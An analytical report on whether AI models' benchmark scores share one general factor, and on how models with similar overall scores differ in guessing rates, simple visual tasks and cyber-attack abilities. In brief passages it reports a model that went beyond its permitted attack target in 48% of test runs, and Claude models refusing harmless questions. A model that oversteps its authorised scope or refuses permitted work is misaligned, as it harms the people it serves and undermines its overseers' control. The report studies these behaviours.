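Epoch points out that benchmarks covering models released over many years will correlate highly with each other. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

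The effect could be substantial. If we treat the median of .68 as an ordinary correlation and assume that half the variance in models' general level comes from their release dates, the correlation among models released at the same time would be about .52, even if their profiles were no more uneven.

The usual reply is that the general factor remains after the time trend is removed, as in Krakauer's analysis of benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac's data also support this. In their sample of 2,415 models, the middle half were submitted within 99 days of one another, yet the results closely resembled those from the sample of 591. A strong positive manifold therefore does not require a long span of years. But the models varied greatly in size, and a model can be submitted long after its base model was released. A convincing test would control for date, size and model family together.

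### What the benchmarks leave out

The ADeLe Team, who have a rival evaluation method, argue that factor analysis needs a stable population of test-takers and a broad set of tests, and that AI has neither. When nearly every model in a generation has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability doesn't vary between models and so can't appear as a factor. The ADeLe Team attribute the conflicting results of Burnell's team, Ilić and Epoch to changing populations and narrow sets of tests, and note that Epoch's component analysis used mostly reasoning and math benchmarks.

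Haznitrama and colleagues' results show that the choice of tests can matter a lot. They adapted three psychological tests, of pattern reasoning, spatial working memory and mental flexibility, and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at .86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, as expected if there is a strong general factor. But scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated at only .09 with the same benchmark average. With so few models, the .09 could easily be far off, but text-based benchmarks alone would never reveal this sort of exception.

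Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others, although the ADeLe Team also consider these claims inconsistent. Factor analysis deals only with differences between models, and much of the jaggedness is common to all of them. In Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, for example, models generally did worse with images than with text, while people did not. A weakness that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the correlations.

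Their criticism of the ECI's scale is harder to answer. A model's score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, so it can shift when Epoch adds more, even if the model's own results stay the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Any law that uses a fixed ECI value would have to deal with both problems.

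The team's alternative is to define the abilities in advance. ADeLe rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, then finds the level of demand at which a model begins to fail on each ability. The team used these profiles to predict which questions a model would answer correctly on tasks that were not used to build the profiles. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. None of the 15 models in that test was more advanced than OpenAI's o1, so it is unclear how well the demand scales distinguish between the strongest current models.

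## Whether the general factor weakens among the strongest models

One factor can dominate a whole sample of AI models and still matter less among the strongest. Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when every laboratory was training larger models on more text, and weakened once laboratories began to specialize in reasoning, code and tool use. Larger data sets from 2026 give little support for such a decline, though none is a proper test of it.

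### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer looked for published scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, and found 246 of the 546 possible scores. Gaps remain because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and laboratories stop reporting scores on the older ones. The main analyses therefore use much less data. Only 22 models have scores on all of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), and 19 of these also have a score on GPQA Diamond.

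Krakauer sorted the 22 models into four periods and ran a principal component analysis on each. The table includes the second eigenvalue, which is the variance of the second component, measured in units of one benchmark's variance.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 – Feb 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
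| Mar 2023 – Mar 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Apr – Sep 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sep 2024 – 2025 | 4 | .43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

By a common rule of thumb, a component counts as a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 1. By that rule, the reported figures suggest a second factor in the first and last periods. Krakauer thinks the second factor in the last period separates depth of search, which helps with competition mathematics, from breadth of recall.

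The reported eigenvalues are too large, however. For four standardized benchmarks, they should add up to 4. Three models can produce only two components, so in the first period the second component must account for the remaining 21% of the variance. Its eigenvalue should therefore be about 0.83, but the reported value is 1.24. The figures for all four periods seem too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, probably because the calculation divides by n in one step and by n − 1 in another. The appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the rescaled values. After rescaling, the first period fails the rule of thumb and the last still passes. The first component's shares of the variance don't change.

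Four models are too few to establish a second factor, whatever the eigenvalue. In an appendix, Krakauer applied parallel analysis, a stricter test that compares the components with those of 10,000 shuffled versions of the scores. It kept only one factor in all seven analyses. Krakauer couldn't apply it to the last period, which has too few models.

The results for seven models suggest that the last period's 64%, which comes from only four models, is weak evidence for or against a general factor. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores explained at least 64% of the variance one time in twenty. With four models it would do so more often, so the last period's result could easily come from unrelated benchmarks, but it could also come from a strong general factor. If two benchmarks truly correlate at .90, a sample of four models can plausibly give any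 correlation from −.45 to nearly 1.

Krakauer puts more weight on the two middle periods, which have eight and seven models. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence in how laboratories build models, arguing that release dates can't raise the correlations much within a period of about six months. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and GPT-4, which is 58 points higher on Krakauer's 100-point scale of general ability. Range restriction could therefore explain the drop. In the four-benchmark version, the share fell from 92% to 80%, which would happen if general ability were 43% less spread out in the later period and profiles were no more uneven than before.

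Chance could also explain the drop. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop in correlation from .90 to .73 between groups of eight and seven models is far from statistically significant (p is about .4).

Krakauer grouped the models by release date, so even a firmly established difference between periods would not show ability differentiation. A small model released in 2025 belongs to the last period, however weak it is. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would have to compare strong and weak models released at about the same time.

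### Why the three trends disagree

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the analysis after each addition. On the four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%.

This is consistent with the fall to 64% because the two calculations use different sets of models. The final window still contains all the weak early models, and the gap between their scores and those of the latest models accounts for most of the variation on every benchmark, so four new models with unusual profiles barely affect the share. It would have stayed high whether or not the general factor had weakened among the newest models, so this result doesn't count against Krakauer's claim either.

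A test for a sudden change in this sequence found one in early 2024 (p = .004). But each window shares all but one of its models with the window before it, so the values are far from independent. Krakauer acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a gradual trend from a change in structure.

In a third calculation, Krakauer removed the effect of time by fitting a straight line between release date and each benchmark's scores, then analyzing how far each model was above or below the line. Across the 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, with a mean of .71.

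Krakauer points out that 77% is also the share in the third period, and concludes that the field as a whole is now at that lower level. But the 19 models include those of 2023, so the figure can't describe only the present. Removing the dates would also have produced about this much of a drop by itself. A share of 90% on five equally good benchmarks means that general ability accounts for .875 of each benchmark's variance. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Suppose it accounts for 56.5% of every benchmark's variance, all of it through general ability. The correlation between benchmarks is then

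(0.875 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.71

and the first component's share is (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77%, although every model's profile is exactly as uneven as before. The detrended result is good evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of release dates. It gives no reason to think that the factor is weaker in later models.

### What remains after removing the general factor

Krakauer next subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, the strongest between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (−.80). MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (.53). Krakauer calls the first pair a reasoning cluster and the second an execution cluster, and concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one ability at the expense of another.

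Most of the negative correlations result from arithmetic. If we subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks that contribute equally, the correlations between these remainders average −.25, even if no ability comes at the expense of any other. Krakauer's average was −.24.

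The two positive pairs are more informative because they go against this built-in tendency. But the second component, which separates the two clusters, accounts for only about 7% of the variance, and the reasoning cluster was unstable. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from .92 in the second period to .13 in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer interprets the fall as specialization, but it's equally possible that seven models are too few to estimate the correlation.

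Two other signs of a growing second dimension are weaker than they look. When DeepSeek V3 was added to the five-benchmark analysis, the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation", but the weights before and after are nearly identical (their cosine is .994). The paper also reports that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9, but that number cannot exceed 1.23 (1/0.9²) when the first component has 90% of the variance. The paper's own summary figure gives 1.23.

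### Coding against science

A study that uses only two benchmarks can include more of the recent models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a science test, for 34 models that ten laboratories released between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation was .72, and each extra point in coding went with about half a point more in science, on average.

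The slopes for individual laboratories differed fivefold, from 1.15 science points per coding point at Google to 0.23 at DeepSeek. Amin treats the slope as a measure of how well a laboratory's methods turn progress in one area into progress in another. Google's slope comes from five models and DeepSeek's from four. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest of the five, Google's slope falls to about 0.57, close to the slope for all laboratories together. The laboratories may well differ, but there are too few models to estimate by how much.

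Amin also found that the five models with the best coding scores were within 1.3 points of one another on the coding test, while their science scores spanned 9.1 points and their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, spanned 26.4. Amin takes this as a sign that the coding test no longer separates the best models. Part of the contrast arises because Amin chose the five by their coding scores, which tends to select models with similar coding scores.

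The scores in Amin's table also allow a rough check of whether stronger models have more uneven profiles. Of the 20 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, MiniMax and Moonshot, nine scored above 75% in coding. The root mean square distance of their science scores from Amin's line was 5.8 points, compared with 11.7 points for the other eleven. The stronger models therefore followed the overall trend more closely. The ceiling of the science test probably explains some of this, since the line already predicts scores of 85% to 88% for the stronger group, which leaves little room above it.

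A large distance from the line doesn't always mean that a model has an unusual profile. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points relative to the line when it had more computation to answer with. Any study that combines scores from different sources risks mistaking differences in settings for differences in ability.

### A larger sample from July 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided much of this problem by using the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every test itself in the same way. The data, from July 6, 2026, cover 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all of the study's twelve benchmarks, which range from graduate-level science to paid professional work. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Only one factor was larger than random data would produce. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91,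 below the cutoff of 1.57.

Most models on the leaderboard came out after the supposed fall of the general factor in late 2024. Zhu sorted 409 configurations into a weaker and a stronger cluster, with median release dates of September 2025 and March 2026. Yet among the 96 configurations with complete scores, the mean rank correlation between benchmarks was .79, much closer to the values in Krakauer's two middle periods than to the .43 in the last. Haznitrama and colleagues also found one dominant factor in scores from the same leaderboard. These results are hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse of the general factor after 2024. A more limited weakening among the strongest models is still possible, because both samples include many weak models, which keep the correlations high.

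Zhu also adjusted for release date, which lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6% in a three-factor analysis. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop may be zero. Keeping only one configuration of each model cut the sample from 96 to 89 but raised the unadjusted share from 74.5% to 90.2%. The share is a poor basis for claims about trends because removing seven configurations changes it so much.

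Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. The three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks. This advantage appeared with linear methods, which made the best predictions, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The scores therefore probably contain some information that one number leaves out, but on average only a small amount.

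None of these results compares strong models with weak ones. Zhu's two clusters, of 302 and 107 configurations, would be a natural starting point, but Zhu used them only to confirm that the models differ mainly along a single dimension.

### An index with four abilities

A Bayesian extension of the ECI, fitted in August 2026, replaces the single capability with four. The expected score on a benchmark is

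c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − D)))

where c is the score from guessing, the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the λs are the benchmark's loadings on them, and D is its difficulty. All the loadings are positive, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

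Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six, from which the method must estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, so the developers added two priors, or assumptions made before fitting the data. They grouped the people in the data into nine tiers, and the first prior requires experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability. The second favors solutions in which each new release in a model family improves on the previous one, and by more if more time has passed. With both priors, all ten runs agreed on the abilities, though four placed the human tiers and 18 older or smaller models differently. Because both priors favor abilities that rise together, the fitted abilities aren't independent evidence of how strongly abilities correlate.

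The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version. Some of that improvement presumably comes from including human test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles and hardly better than chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse, and a single scale can't represent both patterns. Better predictions across a mixed sample of people and models therefore don't imply that models differ from each other in four ways.

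Like the original ECI, the method can't detect ability differentiation, because its loadings are the same for every model. The older question-answering tests provide no evidence about the frontier, because no frontier model has been tested on the eight benchmarks that define question-answering ability. The estimates of that ability for current models come from the priors.

### Benchmark saturation

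A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. This creates a ceiling effect that can look just like differentiation. Several benchmarks in Krakauer's last period were nearly saturated. Krakauer's growth curves for the best scores level off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, so the estimated limit was slightly low, but there is very little room left for improvement.

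Defective questions can lower a benchmark's ceiling, so low scores don't always leave much room for improvement. SciCode, one of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, tests programming for scientific research. On the original version, twelve leading models solved only 9% to 27% of the main problems. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) attributes many of the failures to defects in the benchmark. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.2% of the main problems. The corrections also changed the ranking of the models and widened some gaps. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, for example, grew from two main problems to eight. To check for a ceiling, researchers therefore need to know how many of the questions can be answered correctly, as well as how far the best scores are from 100%.

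Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they can't separate weak models from one another. In Zhu's data, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, bunch together near zero. This lowers the correlations between benchmarks among weak models and could hide real differentiation. A set of old and new benchmarks may have both a ceiling for strong models and a floor for weak ones. These two effects distort the comparison in opposite directions and may not cancel out.

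Epoch AI handles this in its single-domain scores by requiring a model to have at least two benchmark results between 5% and 95% in that domain. Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones also leaves room for the strongest models' scores to differ, but changes in the correlations over time may then come from the new tests instead of the new models.

Saturation does not necessarily make an overall score less precise. In Zhu's price index for AI services, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the typical standard error was 0.084 for the strongest fifth of models and 0.187 for the weakest fifth. The strong models' scores were more precise, even though three benchmarks had saturated, mainly because laboratories and leaderboards test strong models on more benchmarks. However, ability differentiation would show up in what remains of the scores after accounting for overall capability, and the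 correlations among those remainders were too sparse for a factor analysis. The lower precision for weak models is also a problem because noisier scores make their abilities seem less correlated than they are.

### A study that would settle the question

The main obstacle is the number of independent models. When models come in families, such as the successive releases of one laboratory, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

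N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of models, m is the size of each family, and ρ is how strongly profiles correlate within a family. If the 421 configurations that met Zhu's minimum for test coverage came in families of five with a ρ of .8, they would be worth only about 100 unrelated models. Nonlinear studies of people need at least 1,450 participants by one estimate, and there may never be that many independently trained frontier models. The study would have to include as many laboratories as possible and set out in advance how large an effect it could detect.

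Better measurement can make up for some of this. One organization should give every model the same tests under the same conditions, including the same tools and compute limits. Each domain needs several tests with verified answers, so researchers can distinguish skill in the domain from skill at one test. The questions should range from easy to far too hard for current models, and each model should mostly answer questions near its own level, as in adaptive school tests. If researchers keep the result for every question, they can also estimate measurement error separately for weak and strong models.

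They could then fit a model such as

score = a + λ₁g + λ₂g² + d + f + u

in which g is general ability, d is skill in the domain, f is what the model has in common with others from its family, and u is the rest, including measurement error. The variance of d should be free to change with g. Differentiation could appear as a negative λ₂ or as a variance of d that grows with g. Growing variance matters more to a regulator, because it means greater residual scatter among strong models. The model should also include release date and, where known, size or training compute, because Kearns and Zhu both found that such variables account for part of the general factor.

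The sign of λ₂ depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that the ECI's units come from the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. The usual S-shaped curve is a convention, and other curves can fit the data just as well. If researchers allow any rising curve, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. A bend in the relation between g and a benchmark may therefore come from the choice of curve, so researchers should repeat the analysis with several curves.

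Models in the same family tend to resemble each other, so if a few laboratories produce most of the strongest models, one laboratory's priorities can look like a general property of strong models. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, for example, mostly separated Claude models from the rest. Researchers should repeat the analysis leaving out one laboratory at a time. If a result disappears without Anthropic's or Google's models, it is specific to that company. Researchers should also resample whole families instead of single models when they calculate margins of error.

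A limited version of the study is possible now, because Zhu has published the scores and the code. A researcher could rank the 89 distinct models on a benchmark outside the twelve, split the ranking in half, and compare the correlations in the two halves. With groups of that size, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the correlation between any one pair of benchmarks from .79 to about .42, but would probably miss a smaller drop. The scores stop in July 2026, so the comparison would leave out the strongest models released since then.

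## Where models with similar overall scores differ, including in dangerous capabilities

Correlations describe groups of models, so a regulator assessing one model also needs to look at that model's own capability profile. The leading models of autumn 2026 differ slightly in some areas and greatly in others. There is much more public evidence on harmless skills than on dangerous ones.

### How often models guess

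Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, a composite score. The firm also tests factual knowledge and records what a model does when it can't give the right answer. The model may admit that it doesn't know, or it may guess wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

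The table compares this rate with the Index scores of three models at their highest effort settings, which let a model reason longest before answering. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Intelligence Index | Guesses when it can't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
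| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |

Only three Index points separate these models, but the highest guessing rate is more than five times the lowest. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly.

A model can guess less often than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. It's not obvious which model is more dangerous, because confident errors would mislead both a doctor and someone trying to make a weapon.

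Guessing rates can change quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, three models that were also within three Index points of one another. By autumn, Google's leading model guessed far less than Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but this probably doesn't explain why the order of Google's and Anthropic's models reversed.

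The rate of guessing changed even more between two OpenAI releases on the same version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51%, while accuracy rose by only four points. Guessing therefore seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

### Equal totals, different strengths

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same Index score, 53. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex work in a computer terminal, and Fable scored 52%. Astra also led by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable must have done better on other tests for the totals to match. But differences of this size on a single test don't prove much. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only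 66 tasks, so a seven-point difference is about five tasks.

A model with a lower overall score can also do better on a specific test. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the Index, at least five points below Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first. But Sol scored slightly higher (78 against 75) on the firm's robotics test, which measures how well a language model can understand, plan and act in the physical world.

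A model's overall score can rise while its performance on some tasks falls. GPT-6 Astra scored six Index points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 45 Elo points lower on a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of answers, and a 45-point gap means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 turns per task on this test, compared with 45 for Sol, so OpenAI may have made the model more efficient but its work somewhat worse.

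The total score depends on the version of the Index and the model's settings. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the model at 57 instead of 53, after the firm revised its tests. At low effort the same model scores 43, 14 points less than at maximum effort. That gap is larger than the eight points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's fast and cheap Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which scores 54 in a Google table that the software developer Simon Willison describes on his blog.

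### Simple tasks that leading models fail

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for models' weaknesses on easy questions. The 544 questions require skills such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reordering letters, and people typically solved each in about a minute. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions. The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

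The table shows this score for six models. The Index score for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Google's table.

| Model | Intelligence Index | All families | Math and algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | first place | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
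| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Index but came ninth of 18 models here. GPT-6.2 Sol, with the lowest Index score in the table, came second. The scoring method exaggerates these gaps because small error rates add up over 16 answers. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on the main score. Some of the Claude models' failures were also refusals to answer harmless questions. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise Fable 5.2 from 73.7% to 76.9%.

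The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may also have favored OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel failed it at least once in four tries. The panel began with two models each from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and they later added one more each from Google and Anthropic. If a company's newer models share the weaknesses of its older ones, the test covers more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than of OpenAI's.

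Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes, and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72%. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, which explains only part of this high share.

People had a different pattern of errors from the models. On a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on math and algorithmic tasks (76%). On the final set, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on math and algorithmic tasks. A person and a model with the same overall score can therefore have opposite weaknesses.

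Two other visual tests support this finding. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing what a picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in all three runs. All the models share this kind of weakness, so it doesn't help a regulator tell them apart.

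In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first or tied for first in 14 of 21 visual abilities, while two Chinese models, Qwen-3.8-Max and Seed-Evolving, were ahead in the other seven. Each ability was tested with about 137 questions on average, so some of those leads could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues' scores for 18 models allow another rough test of whether stronger models have more uneven profiles. Among the nine models with the best overall results, math scores exceeded vision scores by an average of 19 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Among the other nine, the average gap was 34 points, with a standard deviation of 12. The stronger models look more even, but this is partly because their math scores are close to 100%.

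Converting the scores with Kearns's formula, taking chance as zero, reduces this ceiling effect. On that scale, the average gap is 1.7 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.6 among the stronger models and 0.8 among the weaker. Math and vision scores correlate at .73 in the stronger group and .79 in the weaker. Only a very large difference would show up in groups of nine models, but these results give no sign that unevenness grows with ability.

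### How training could push abilities apart

A plausible explanation for uneven profiles starts with pretraining. Learning to predict enormous amounts of varied text should improve many of a model's abilities at once. Epoch AI points out that, as language models grew, the same training on largely uncurated text let them overtake systems designed for particular language tasks. The strong correlations between benchmarks are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with Epoch's "contingent" world.

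Reinforcement learning, which rewards success on tasks the developer has chosen, should make abilities diverge if the gains stay close to those tasks. Most of the evidence is indirect. For example, Burnell's team found that instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse text prediction. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred freely. But developers might invest just as much even if transfer were excellent. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on different sets of tasks and compare the copies across all domains.

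The way developers score answers can also affect how often a model guesses. If a test gives credit for right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, guessing can only raise the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such scoring gives models and the laboratories that train them an incentive to attempt every question. Differences in scoring would explain why models with similar knowledge guess at very different rates, but laboratories rarely publish enough about their training rewards to confirm this.

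The evidence on reasoning at the time of use is much better, because researchers can change the effort setting while keeping the model the same. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on math and algorithmic tasks at low effort and 97.5% at high effort, while its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. More reasoning therefore turned an 11.7-point lead for vision into a 27.6-point lead for math and algorithmic tasks. Not every model responds this strongly. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score hardly changed between its lowest and highest effort settings.

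Tools probably have similar effects. A model that can run code no longer has to do arithmetic itself, but running code may not help it notice a half-hidden key in a photograph. Comparing published scores can't show how large these effects are, because tests that allow tools usually contain different tasks from tests that don't.

A laboratory's priorities influence all of these choices. Anthropic's focus on agentic coding may explain Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component. Claude models also tend to do well on professional work and poorly on simple pictures, which fits that focus, though no one has shown that the focus caused this pattern.

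### Do general scores predict dangerous abilities?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which predates most current safety tests, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. About half of the benchmarks largely measured general capability or training compute. For weaponization risk, safety scores had a significant negative correlation with general capability, so the more capable models were also more hazardous. A composite score would therefore have been a useful warning sign for the models of that period.

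METR's time horizons give an idea of how much two models with the same composite score can still differ. They are relevant to automated AI research, which requires long stretches of independent work. The ECI left 15% of the variance in their logarithm unexplained. Suppose that horizons vary across models with a standard deviation of four doublings. The standard deviation of the part that the ECI doesn't explain is then

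4 × √0.15 = 1.55 doublings

or a factor of about 2.9. A model with a predicted horizon of one hour could easily have an actual horizon of 20 minutes or three hours. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index launched, so this error would be worth about eight points.

The most detailed public data are on cyberattack capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

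These figures show that Mythos Preview was strong in cyber for its release date. They don't show that it was strong in cyber relative to its overall score, because a model seven months ahead in everything would give the same result. To detect an uneven profile, researchers have to compare a model's cyber score with its general score. Epoch AI's single-domain scores allow this comparison, and Epoch AI notes that they can also reveal sudden jumps in one domain.

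The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. Mythos Preview completed the harder network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If two equally able models each made ten attempts and succeeded three times in total, one model would have all three successes about a fifth of the time. Comparing Mythos Preview with any single other model therefore gives only weak evidence of a difference, but chance is a less likely explanation because all the other models failed.

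CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, also requires models to complete attacks from start to finish. The differences are large:

| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 0% |

At its release, Google presented Gemini 3 Pro as the best model on nineteen varied benchmarks, yet it scored 0% here, completing none of the attacks. This is better evidence that general benchmarks didn't measure this skill than that Gemini 3 Pro was unusually weak in cyber for its general ability. It is older than the Claude models in the table, and on a test this hard, a model can make real progress and still score zero.

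Successive models from one company provide a cleaner comparison. OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, could turn known software flaws into working attacks, called exploits. Astra ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 30.3% on ExploitGym, while Astra scored 100% and 42.4%. Readers could infer little about these increases from Astra's six-point gain on the Intelligence Index, especially since Astra did worse than Sol on some other tests.

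Models may be closer to the maximum achievable score on ExploitGym than these scores suggest. Its developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required kind of attack under the default settings. If the true figure is 65% and OpenAI used those settings, Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws that could be exploited. Familiarity with old flaws could also raise scores, so OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws discovered between June and August 2026.

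Li (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber ability. OpenAI assesses biology and AI self-improvement separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes testing Astra's successor for the Critical level in cyber, the lower "High" level in AI self-improvement, and both levels in biology. The company therefore seems to think these abilities are at different stages, though its levels don't measure all three on a common scale.

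Danger also depends on what a model does with its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The more capable model behaved better on this test, so a regulator can't infer how a model will behave from a rise in its general or cyber ability.

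### Different skills within one dangerous domain

Even a score for one domain can combine abilities that don't rise together. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit for it. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index mostly test exploit writing, and Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance there. Epoch was much less sure that the model was a major advance in finding flaws.

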